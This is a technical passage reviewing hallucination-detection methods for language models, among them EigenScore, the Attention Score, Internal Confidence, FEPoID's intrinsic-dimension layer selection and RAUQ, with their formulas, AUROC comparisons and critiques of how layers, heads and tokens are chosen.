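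*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower AUROC for EigenScore, 0.59, with Llama-2-7B on the human-annotated passages in FAVA-Annotation. The middle layer is probably not the main reason. Each label applied to one given passage, while EigenScore measures how much a set of samples varies. The samples also came from GPT-3, although the hidden states came from Llama-2-7B. GPT-3's samples may be consistent about a topic even when a particular passage on it contains an error.

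Wang and colleagues object to fixed layers more generally, because the best layer in their experiments varied substantially between datasets and models. However, they used trained probes to find it. The layer where a probe best separates right from wrong answers may not be the layer where the variation among ten answers is most informative, so a selection gap measured with probes doesn't necessarily apply to EigenScore.

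### Attention Score: every head, every token

Sampling ten or more answers is slow. Sriramanan and colleagues timed EigenScore at about 98 seconds per example, against 0.22 seconds for their own Attention Score at all 32 layers. The Attention Score needs only one pass of the model over an existing text, and another model can have written that text. For a layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, and a prompt and answer with $m$ tokens between them, it is

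$$A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log a_{jj}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $a_{jj}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the weight that token $j$ puts on itself in head $h$. An attention map is lower-triangular, so its determinant is simply the product of these diagonal weights. The inner sum is therefore the log-determinant of the map, and the software can compute it without finding any eigenvalues separately.

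Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the score with two versions of an article about a dinosaur documentary. In an intermediate layer of Llama-2-7B, the tokens of the true title, "The Ballad of Big Al", had an average log weight of −5.85, and those of the false title, "The Song of Big Al", had an average of −5.42. These averages correspond to typical self-weights of about 0.003 and 0.004. The false version of a broadcaster's name also had a higher value than the true one.

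Later papers disagree about how to interpret the score. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) also associates high values with hallucinations, while *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats a weak diagonal as a possible sign of hallucination. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the score as a measure of confidence based on attention to the preceding token, but those attention weights lie next to the diagonal, not on it. Reversing the score's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28, but it can't explain a result close to 0.5.

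The choice of tokens affects the score partly through text length, and dividing by $m$ doesn't remove this effect. The weights of token $j$ are spread over $j$ tokens, so self-weights tend to fall as a text gets longer. If attention were perfectly even, $a_{jj}$ would be $1/j$, and the score would be −3.64 for a text of 100 tokens and −5.91 for one of 1,000.

The prompt can also outweigh the answer in the score. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the prompt's part of the sum is the same whatever the answer. With a 900-token prompt and a 20-token answer, only about 2 per cent of the terms come from the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the score's weak performance to including prompt tokens and averaging over all heads rather than selecting some.

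The choice of layer is less settled than the choice of heads and tokens. Sriramanan and colleagues tried all 32 layers on labelled data and reported the best result, so their published AUROCs are for the oracle layer.

| Texts scored | Model used to compute the score | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation passages | Llama-2-7B | 21 | 0.72 |
| FAVA-Annotation passages | Vicuna-7B | 19 | 0.72 |
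| FAVA-Annotation passages | Llama-3-8B | 23 | 0.68 |
| Articles with inserted errors, references in the prompt | Llama-2 | Not stated | 0.70 |
| News summaries by Llama-2-7B itself | Llama-2-7B | Not stated | 0.54 |
| News summaries by four other models | Llama-2-7B | Not stated | 0.58 |

Long prompts may partly explain the low values for summaries, where the prompt contains the news article. They can't be the whole explanation, because the articles with inserted errors also had long references in the prompt and still reached 0.70.

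Luck also contributes to each AUROC in the table. FAVA-Annotation has 334 passages in this evaluation. If 32 layers were uninformative and independent of one another, the best of them would be expected to reach about 0.57. The Attention Score's AUROC is well above that. But among 50 passages chosen for one kind of error, a wrong relation between two things, luck alone could produce about 0.67, and the best layer reached only 0.64. Real layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, but 50 passages are too few to show reliably which layer is best.

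For entity errors, relation errors, invented content and subjective claims, the best layer was 20 or 21. For unverifiable claims it was layer 5, with an AUROC of 0.68 on 174 passages, where chance would give about 0.59. Early layers were also best on a dataset of single sentences, each scored together with the sentences before it. The best layer therefore probably does vary in some cases, and a fixed layer around 20 would miss this.

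Sriramanan and colleagues recommend layers 19 to 23 for a model with 32 layers. They also found that only 5 to 50 labelled pairs gave roughly the same pattern across layers as the full dataset. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* uses a labelled validation set to choose the layer. So researchers have often used labels to choose the layer, even though computing the score doesn't require them.

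*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.67 for the Attention Score, with Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets. The range was 0.49 to 0.54 on CoQA and 0.59 to 0.67 on the HaluEval questions. These tests used a different model and a different kind of text from the FAVA-Annotation tests, so the drop from 0.72 can't be attributed to the layer. The results do show that the same formula can be useful on one dataset and close to chance on another.

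### Internal Confidence: weights around a decision center

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, estimate whether a model can answer a question before it generates anything. A user could then look up documents or pass the question to a larger model without paying for an answer first. The prompt asks the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately. The software then calculates how strongly the hidden state favours "Yes",

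$$P(\text{Yes} \mid z_t^{(\ell)}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\text{Yes}} \cdot z_t^{(\ell)})}{\exp(w_{\text{Yes}} \cdot z_t^{(\ell)}) + \exp(w_{\text{No}} \cdot z_t^{(\ell)})}$$

where $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ come from the matrix that normally converts the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities. The same calculation at every layer and at each of the last few tokens gives a grid of estimates.

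Chen, de Melo and colleagues call the place in this grid with the highest AUROC the decision center. The score is a weighted average over the grid, and the weights fall off with distance from the center:

$$\text{IC} = \sum_t \sum_\ell w_t\, w_\ell\, P(\text{Yes} \mid z_t^{(\ell)}), \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(-\alpha (c - j)^2)}{\sum_m \exp(-\alpha (c - m)^2)}$$

Here $c$ is the center, chosen separately for layers and tokens, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weights fall. By default, the center is the last layer and the last token, and $\alpha = 1$.

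In their own example, Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics dataset GSM8K, the best center was away from the default, at layer 27 and not at the last token. They kept the default because finding the best center takes labelled examples, which they wanted to avoid, and because it tended to be near the last layers and tokens in other cases. They expected the weighted average to capture some of the benefit of a better center nearby.

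The weights, however, fall off so quickly that layers and tokens far from the center contribute almost nothing. With the default settings, the last layer gets 72 per cent of the weight, the second-last 27 per cent and the third-last about 1 per cent, and the same holds for tokens. The last two layers at the last two tokens therefore make up 97 per cent of the score. Layer 27 of 32 gets a weight of about one hundred-billionth, so Internal Confidence can correct a center that is off by one layer but not one that is off by five.

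Chen, de Melo and colleagues compared the score with the estimate at the last layer and token alone, and with a plain average over the grid. The table gives the mean AUROC over TriviaQA, GSM8K and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Model | Last layer and token only | Plain average | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.598 | 0.574 | 0.598 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.642 |
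| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

Weighting raised AUROC by 0.087 for Llama and 0.062 for Qwen compared with the single estimate, and made no difference for Phi. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of neighbouring layers from that of neighbouring tokens, so some or all of the gain may come from the tokens. The gain also varies greatly between datasets. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.687 on TriviaQA but fell slightly on SciQ. On two harder datasets, SimpleQA and MuSiQue, weighting changed AUROC by at most 0.02 for Phi and Llama.

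Internal Confidence is fast, but other scores are often more accurate. For Qwen on GSM8K, it took 0.3 seconds per question and reached 0.668. The probability of the complete generated answer reached 0.685 but took 25 seconds, because the model had to write the answer first. On TriviaQA, the best score computed after answering reached 0.781, compared with 0.719 for Internal Confidence. With Phi on GSM8K, even a simple score computed from the question alone, the improbability of its words, did much better than Internal Confidence, at 0.636 against 0.539.

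On TruthfulQA, the default center, at the last layer and token, worked badly for Phi and Llama. AUROC there was 0.396 for Phi and 0.433 for Llama, so "Yes" was more likely for questions the models got wrong. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in this dataset may well be confident about it. Using 100 labelled examples, Chen, de Melo and colleagues found that the best layer was 9 for Phi, 7 for Llama and 23 for Qwen. When they moved the center to that layer, Internal Confidence reached 0.564 for Phi and 0.632 for Llama. These two results therefore belong with selection by labels, although the paper describes the method as training-free.

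### When a fixed position is enough

A fixed position is perfectly stable and avoids the loss from mixing scores on different scales. It needs no calibration data or extra computation. It can't overfit the user's data, but it can be overfitted to the experiments that suggested it, such as the single model and dataset behind EigenScore's middle layer.

Fixing the layer in advance does little harm when a score performs about equally well across nearby layers, but that stability doesn't make the score useful. Sriramanan and colleagues also tested a Hidden Score, the log-determinant of all the hidden states in one text. It was very stable across layers on FAVA-Annotation, but its best AUROC with Llama-2-7B was only 0.58. The Attention Score varied much more between layers but reached 0.72. A user who can't choose the layer well may lose much of that advantage.

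A good position for one score can also be a poor one for another. EigenScore did best near the middle of LLaMA-7B and worse at the last layer, while Internal Confidence works best near the last layer on TriviaQA and SciQ. One likely reason is that the model applies its output matrix only to the last layer, so earlier hidden states may hold the same information in a form that this matrix can't convert into a meaningful probability. A trained probe doesn't have this limitation because it can learn a different direction at each layer. Evidence that the middle layer is best for probes is therefore weak support for using that layer with a fixed formula.

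A fixed token position can be a poor choice too. Wang and colleagues found that stopping at the end of the first sentence improved their probes and every other detector they tested.

Averaging over neighbouring layers partly helps when the best layer shifts by one or two places. Weights that fall off more slowly would cover larger shifts, but they would also give more weight to uninformative layers, and the plain average did worse than Internal Confidence for all three models. If the best layer can be 7 on one dataset and close to 32 on another, narrow weights around a single centre won't suit both. RAUQ fixes only the range of layers in advance, a middle third, and uses the answer itself to choose the head within each layer.

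## Choosing a layer from intrinsic dimension: FEPoID

The best layer can vary with the dataset or the model, which a fixed choice of layer doesn't account for. FEPoID (First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension) selects a layer for each pairing of dataset and model using only hidden states. A probe trained on labelled answers then takes the hidden states from that layer as input.

### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

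Suppose we record one hidden state per answer at a given layer, for several thousand answers. Each vector has thousands of components, but the vectors may vary in far fewer independent ways. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. For example, points along a bent wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any of them.

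TwoNN, introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

1. For every point $i$, the software finds the distance $r_{i,1}$ to the nearest other point and the distance $r_{i,2}$ to the second nearest.
2. It computes the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$, which is at least 1.
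3. It compares the observed ratios with the distribution expected in $d$ dimensions.

The volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points are about equally dense out to the second neighbour, the share of ratios up to $\mu$ is therefore

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In a plane this happens for a quarter of them, and in ten dimensions for one in 1,024. The density itself cancels out. Rearranging the formula gives

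$$d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

The software plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ for all the observed ratios and fits a straight line, whose slope is the estimate. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating by hand, $d \approx \log 2/\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the median ratio, at which $F = 0.5$. A median of 1.41 gives a dimension of 2, 1.07 gives about 10, and 1.05 gives about 14. At the dimensions typical of language models, the estimate depends on differences of a few per cent between two distances.

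TwoNN uses only two neighbours, which limits the error from variations in density. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates it among the best of the estimators that treat the data as locally flat. But noise distorts very short distances the most. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) therefore extended the method to more distant neighbours. Their version, Gride, is more robust to noise.

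### The first effective peak

FEPoID goes through the layers from first to last and stops at the first one whose dimension $d_\ell$ is higher than that of the layer before it and of each of the next $w$ layers:

$$\hat\ell = \min\{\ell : d_\ell > d_{\ell-1} \text{ and } d_\ell > d_{\ell+j} \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, w\}$$

The look-ahead window $w$ prevents the rule from stopping at a small bump on the way up. Here is an invented model with ten layers:

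| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 8 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 19 |

With $w = 3$, the rule discards the peak at layer 2, where the dimension is 12, because the dimension is higher at layers 4 and 5. It chooses layer 5, where the dimension is 16 and the next three values are 14, 12 and 11. A rule that took the highest dimension would choose layer 10.

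The chosen layer depends on the window length $w$. With $w = 1$ the rule would stop at layer 2, and with $w = 5$ the window would reach the dimension of 19 at layer 10 and rule out layer 5. A very long window therefore turns FEPoID into the maximum-dimension rule. Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for most of their models but $w = 3$ for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so a window of 7 would have covered nearly half of it. They report that AUROC barely changed over a wide range of windows, except on TriviaQA with truncated answers, where longer windows gave visibly higher AUROC.

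### Why the first peak and not the highest

The usual explanation of the first peak is that the model forms an abstract representation of the text there. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They fed short passages from books, websites and Wikipedia to five 32-layer language models and applied Gride to the last token's hidden states. In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. The peak shrank when they shuffled the words, and untrained models had none. Probes for grammar and meaning also began to work reasonably well around the peak. They found a second, usually smaller peak near the last layers but did not analyse it further.

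Wang and colleagues interpret the first peak in the same way, and describe the hidden states at the later peak as too complex or redundant for detecting hallucinations. In their data, however, the later peak is often the higher one. If choosing the first effective peak and choosing the highest peak give the same AUROC to four decimal places, the two rules have almost certainly chosen the same layer. By this test, the first effective peak was also the highest in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset where the prompt included a passage to answer from (with the hidden state read at the end of the first sentence). On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where the prompt contained only a question, it was not the highest for any of the five models.

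The difference matters a lot on those two datasets. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, a probe scored 0.703 at the layer of maximum dimension and 0.848 at the first effective peak. Most of FEPoID's advantage over the maximum-dimension rule comes from these question-only prompts.

An earlier label-free rule selects a different layer. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) recommend the layer where the dimension reaches a minimum after the first peak. In the invented model this would be layer 8, if we ignore the bump at layer 2. Their evidence comes mainly from models of proteins and images, in which the hidden states at the minimum grouped best by protein family or image class. In a brief test with Llama 2 70B, sentences also grouped best by sentiment at the first minimum.

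Cheng and colleagues dispute this rule for language models because their probes already picked up meaning at the peak. The two results are hard to compare directly because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens in their protein and image models and tested whether similar items lie close together, which a trained probe doesn't require. Neither study tested whether an answer was right.

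Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by training linear probes at the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on either side. In five tests, the probes had to judge whether answers were correct. In the other three, which used unrelated texts, they had to detect sentences with a randomly replaced word, classify news articles by topic, or classify encyclopedia entries by the kind of thing described. The chosen layer came first or tied for first in five of the eight tests and was at most 0.002 behind the best layer in the others.

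This supports the choice of layer better than it supports the explanation. On news topics, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984, too close to tell them apart. On encyclopedia entries, the preceding layer was slightly better. For answer correctness, moving one layer away lowered the score by 0.019 on average and moving three away lowered it by 0.024, but the curves are uneven. On PsiLoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, the score dropped from 0.885 to 0.792 one layer deeper and was back at 0.873 two layers after that. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a change this large probably comes from how the probe was trained. A better layer could also lie more than three layers away.

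### The rival criteria

Wang and colleagues compared FEPoID with six other criteria for placing a probe. The last row of the table belongs to a separate detector.

| Criterion | What it measures at each layer | Labels needed to choose the layer |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | How evenly the hidden states spread over different directions, as an effective number of directions | No |
| Curvature | How sharply the path from one token's hidden state to the next one's turns | No |
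| Maximum dimension | The TwoNN estimate, of which the highest wins | No |
| Validation loss | The error of a trained probe on held-out answers | Yes |
| Relative gradient norm | The size of the loss gradient compared with the size of the parameters | Yes |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | The average gradient compared with its variation between examples | Yes |
| Layer after maximum local dimension | The local intrinsic dimension around individual answers | No |

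RankMe divides the singular values of the matrix of hidden states by their sum to get shares $p_k$, then computes $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. If the hidden states vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the result is 10. The two gradient criteria come from research on fine-tuning, where they help decide which layers to retrain.

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) gives every answer its own estimate, while TwoNN gives one for the whole dataset. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the standard estimate at a point $x$ with $k$ neighbours, which amounts to

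$$d_{\text{local}} = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

where $r_j$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The LID detector uses this number directly as its uncertainty score, on the assumption that hidden states of true answers have a simpler structure. Its average AUROC was only 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues also found LID layers that did clearly better than the one right after the maximum, so the choice of layer explains part of the poor result.

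### FEPoID against a labelled choice

The main evaluation used five question-answering datasets (CoQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA) and two summarization datasets (HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail). The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and generated the answers themselves. An answer that exactly matched the reference counted as right, and another language model judged the rest. The summary labels came from TrueTeacher, an automatic method for labelling factual consistency. Each question-answering dataset supplied 9,000 examples for training the probe, 1,000 for validation and 7,405 to 10,000 for testing. The table gives the mean AUROC with the hidden state read at the last generated token.

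| Model and task | RankMe | Curvature | Maximum dimension | Validation loss | FEPoID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions | 0.6860 | 0.6970 | 0.6843 | 0.7250 | 0.7253 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions | 0.7394 | 0.8472 | 0.8071 | 0.8457 | 0.8531 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.7013 | 0.7695 | 0.7373 | 0.7853 | 0.7895 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, questions | 0.6696 | 0.7204 | 0.7238 | 0.7536 | 0.7542 |
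| Llama-3.2-1B, questions | 0.6102 | 0.7022 | 0.6476 | 0.7105 | 0.7061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summaries | 0.5924 | 0.5708 | 0.5997 | 0.5910 | 0.6080 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, summaries | 0.7009 | 0.7409 | 0.7342 | 0.7116 | 0.7711 |

FEPoID has the highest mean in six of the seven rows. Validation loss has a higher mean on the 1B model, despite the shorter window. Neither gradient criterion ranks in the top three in any row.

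On questions, FEPoID and validation loss perform almost equally well. With about 10,000 test answers, the standard error of a single AUROC near 0.75 is roughly 0.005, so a lead of 0.0003 is negligible. The means are also close because differences between datasets cancel out. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FEPoID was 0.021 ahead on SQuAD and 0.013 ahead on HotpotQA, but 0.035 behind on TriviaQA. FEPoID's selection gap on TriviaQA must therefore be at least 0.035, since the oracle layer can't be worse than the layer selected by validation loss. That gap is large for a rule that Wang and colleagues describe as consistently finding optimal or near-optimal layers.

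The lead is larger on summaries, at 0.017 for Llama and 0.060 for Mistral. The lead for Mistral exceeds 0.05 on both datasets, which is too much to attribute to the choice of test examples. For Llama, the best result is only 0.608, so the detector would be of little practical use whichever layer it used.

Validation AUROC is also a stronger way to use labels than validation loss. A probe's loss depends on how close its probabilities are to the true labels, whereas AUROC depends only on how those probabilities rank the answers. An overconfident probe can therefore have a high loss and still rank the answers best. Lee and colleagues chose layers by cross-validated AUROC, the same measure they used for the final test. FEPoID's lead may be smaller against a sweep that chooses layers this way.

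### Whether the peak is really a peak in dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that TwoNN and related estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of hidden states. On data of known dimension, the estimates were far too low when the dimension was high. A constant bias would leave the peaks in place, but Schulte and Rügamer also give a reason to doubt the peaks. A neural network layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it can't raise the dimension of the data, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

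This argument is less conclusive for hidden states read at a single token. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the last token's hidden state depends on more than its own state one layer earlier. Its true dimension can increase, even if the dimension of all the tokens' states together cannot. Schulte and Rügamer's second argument avoids this problem. Language models have a finite vocabulary, so finite texts can produce only separate points, which have dimension zero at every layer. By that strict definition the dimension never rises or falls, but the argument does not explain what the estimates respond to.

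One possible answer, based on their measurements, is that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushes the ratios between them towards 1 and raises the estimates. The estimates also rise and fall with an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

FEPoID can work whatever TwoNN measures, as long as the peak falls on a good layer. RankMe also measures how evenly hidden states are spread, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the layer where RankMe is highest gave about the same AUROC as choosing the layer where TwoNN is highest. On Mistral, RankMe did much worse. At least on Llama, FEPoID's performance may therefore depend more on taking the first peak than on using TwoNN. Applying the first-peak rule to RankMe would show how much the estimator matters.

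### What the rule saves

The complete detector uses 10,000 labelled answers per question-answering dataset, 9,000 to train the probe and 1,000 to decide which version to keep. Anyone who has these labels can also use them to choose the layer.

FEPoID also saves little computing time. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, estimating the dimension at all 32 layers took 10 seconds on average, and training and validating a probe at all 32 took 30. FEPoID still requires training a probe at the chosen layer, which adds about a second. It therefore saves less than 20 seconds in a procedure that first has the model generate thousands of answers and a second model judge them.

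The saving would be much larger for PEP, where a full sweep of the largest model could take over two months. The layer that suits an ordinary probe may not be the best one for PEP, but it would be a reasonable place to start.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, reduce the computation needed for a sweep in another way. They train probes at a few layers, fit a statistical model to the results and use it to pick the next layer to try. This method, Bayesian optimization, requires labels and a full round of training for every trial. They prove that the search approaches the best layer as the number of trials grows, but the proof has little practical value for a 28-layer model, where 28 trials cover every layer. Their default layer is at 95 per cent of the depth, far later than the first peak usually is. FEPoID could supply a first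 layer for such a search with almost no extra computation.

FEPoID could also help when labels are scarce. With only a hundred labelled answers, a researcher who sets some aside to compare layers has fewer left for training, and the comparison is noisy. FEPoID chooses a layer using only unlabelled answers, which are easy to produce, so all the labels can be used to train the probe. The published results use thousands of labels, so they don't show how large this benefit would be.

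A third use of FEPoID would be to choose the layer for a score that needs no probe, such as EigenScore, which would make the whole method label-free. But FEPoID's results are for trained probes and may not carry over to a score computed with a fixed formula.

### Reading at the end of the first sentence

The choice of token made a bigger difference than the choice between the best criteria. In the results above, the probe reads the last generated token because its hidden state can reflect the whole answer. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often continues after answering until it reaches the 30-token limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated this in further sentences until it was cut off. Another time, it first said that two film directors did not have the same nationality and then concluded that they did. The hidden state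 at the last token partly reflects this extra text.

Earlier work found a stronger signal at the tokens that state the answer. Locating these tokens requires the correct answer and often a second language model. Wang and colleagues approximate their location with the end of the first sentence, since models tend to answer early. A simple program finds the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or a person's initials, and the probe reads the hidden state there. They call this method first-sentence truncation, and it needs no labels. The table gives FEPoID's mean AUROC on the five question-answering datasets.

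| Model | Last token | End of first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7253 | 0.8752 | 0.150 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8531 | 0.8687 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7895 | 0.8581 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.8339 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.7860 | 0.080 |

Mistral gains little because it usually stops by itself after one sentence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gains so much that even the worst criterion with truncation, the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.7285, does slightly better than FEPoID without truncation. Truncation also removes most of the difference between the two instruction-tuned models. Mistral's probes seemed far better than Llama's at the last token, mainly because of where the probe read Llama's answers.

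The ranking of the criteria hardly changes. FEPoID now does better than the validation loss criterion on all five models, including the 1B model, but by 0.006 at most. Curvature, which also needs no labels, is between 0.005 and 0.023 behind FEPoID.

Wang and colleagues also used the silhouette score to measure how clearly right and wrong answers separate in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. With truncation, the score rose from 0.006 to 0.101 on TriviaQA and from 0.012 to 0.261 on PsiLoQA, but stayed close to zero on HotpotQA. The intrinsic dimension at the selected layers changed little, even though detection improved a great deal. A user who has only unlabelled answers therefore can't use the dimension's value to predict how well a probe will work on the chosen layer.

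Truncation suits short factual answers, the kind required in all five datasets. If a model reasons before it answers, the first sentence ends before the answer appears. In a summary, the error may be in any sentence, and the summarization results above use the last token.

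## Choosing one attention head per layer: RAUQ

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) chooses attention heads from the answer being assessed and combines their weights with the answer's token probabilities. Unlike FEPoID, it needs neither a collection of answers nor a trained probe.

### Attention drops at wrong tokens

RAUQ grew out of examples like the falcon in Henry VIII's portrait, where one head's attention to the preceding token dropped at the wrong word. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw the same pattern when a model gave Japan as the origin of fortune cookies and when it invented a number in a summary. They then compared Llama-3.1 8B's right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA. In the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, that weight was clearly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Averaging over all heads in the layer largely hid the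 difference. The difference was much smaller for the token two places back and almost zero for tokens further back.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found something similar in another model, Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers had the model write biographies and correlated each head's attention to the preceding token with whether the new token belonged to a false claim. Most heads showed almost no correlation and a few showed a moderate one. Correlations were again strongest for the immediately preceding token. Six of its authors also worked on RAUQ, so this is not independent confirmation.

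The correlations were positive in some heads and negative in others, so in some heads attention to the preceding token rises at false claims. Using a drop in attention to detect false claims would give wrong results in those heads.

The individual examples also don't show whether the drop marks an error or just a certain kind of word. "Falcon" is the word that answers the question, and attention might have dropped there even if the model had correctly written "gloves". Comparing groups of right and wrong answers helps, but those answers belong to different questions. RAUQ also uses layers 10 to 22 of Llama-3.1 8B, while the falcon example comes from layer 29 and the fortune cookie example from layer 30.

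### From attention weights to a score

RAUQ scores an answer of $N$ tokens in four steps.

1. In each layer $\ell$, the software averages every head's weight on the preceding token over the answer and keeps the head with the highest average,

$$h_\ell = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a_{i,i-1}^{(\ell,h)}$$

2. It computes a confidence for each token. The first token's confidence is its probability $p_1$. For every later token,

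$$c_\ell(i) = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}^{(\ell,h_\ell)}\, c_\ell(i-1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

3. The layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidences,

$$u_\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log c_\ell(i)$$

4. The final score is the highest $u_\ell$ in roughly the middle third of the layers.

The second step carries low confidence forward from one token to the next. After a wrong word, a model may assign high probabilities to the words that follow because they fit the mistake, but the low confidence of the earlier word still reduces their confidence scores. With $\alpha = 1$ the attention term disappears, and the score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

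Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the value for base models (models without instruction tuning). The table compares a head whose attention weight on the preceding token drops at the third token with another whose weight stays the same.

| | Weights 0.6, then 0.1 | Weights 0.6, then 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of token 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
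| Confidence of token 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.900 = 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Confidence of token 3 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.592 = 0.187 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.592 = 0.424 |
| Uncertainty of the layer | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Without the attention term, both answers would score 0.23. Attention has a large influence at this value of $\alpha$. The drop in attention from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the third token's confidence by 0.24, while a fall in that token's own probability from 1 to 0 would lower it by only 0.20.

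In each layer, RAUQ uses the head that attends most to the preceding token, and its fourth step takes the maximum uncertainty across layers. All layers share the same token probabilities, so one layer can get a higher uncertainty than another only through lower attention weights. The maximum therefore favours the layer whose selected head attends least to the preceding token, and that layer could determine the score for most answers.

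The score also depends on length, even though the third step takes an average. If a model assigns probability 1 to every token and the attention weight is always 0.6, a two-token answer scores 0.19 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.85, because the first token has a confidence of 1 and later ones fall towards 0.38. This matters little when answers are about equally long, but when lengths vary, RAUQ will tend to rate longer answers as more uncertain.

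### Which heads the rule finds

As defined, the first step looks for previous-token heads, which interpretability researchers have known about for years. Such a head copies information about each token to the position after it, which later layers can use, for example, to recognise a repeated phrase and continue it. In Llama models, the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as their content, so a head can learn to attend to the previous token almost regardless of the words. Its average weight on that token will then be high on nearly any text, and the same head should be chosen for most answers. The choice can therefore be consistent for a reason unrelated to errors.

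The released code suggests a slightly different kind of head, one whose tokens attend to themselves. RAUQ is part of LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores. In the library's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs*, the weights stored for a token come from the step that predicts it. The newest token in the model at that step is the preceding one, so the weight on "the preceding token" is that token's weight on itself. This reading fits a remark by Vazhentsev and colleagues that such weights correspond to the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which lie on its diagonal. It would also explain why they describe the Attention Score as a measure of attention to the preceding token.

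If this reading is right, the chosen heads are ones in which the newest token attends mainly to itself while the model predicts the next token, not previous-token heads in the usual sense. A drop in that attention weight would then mean that the model draws more on the rest of the text when it predicts a wrong word. The argument about stability still applies, because a head can favour distance zero just as it can favour distance one.

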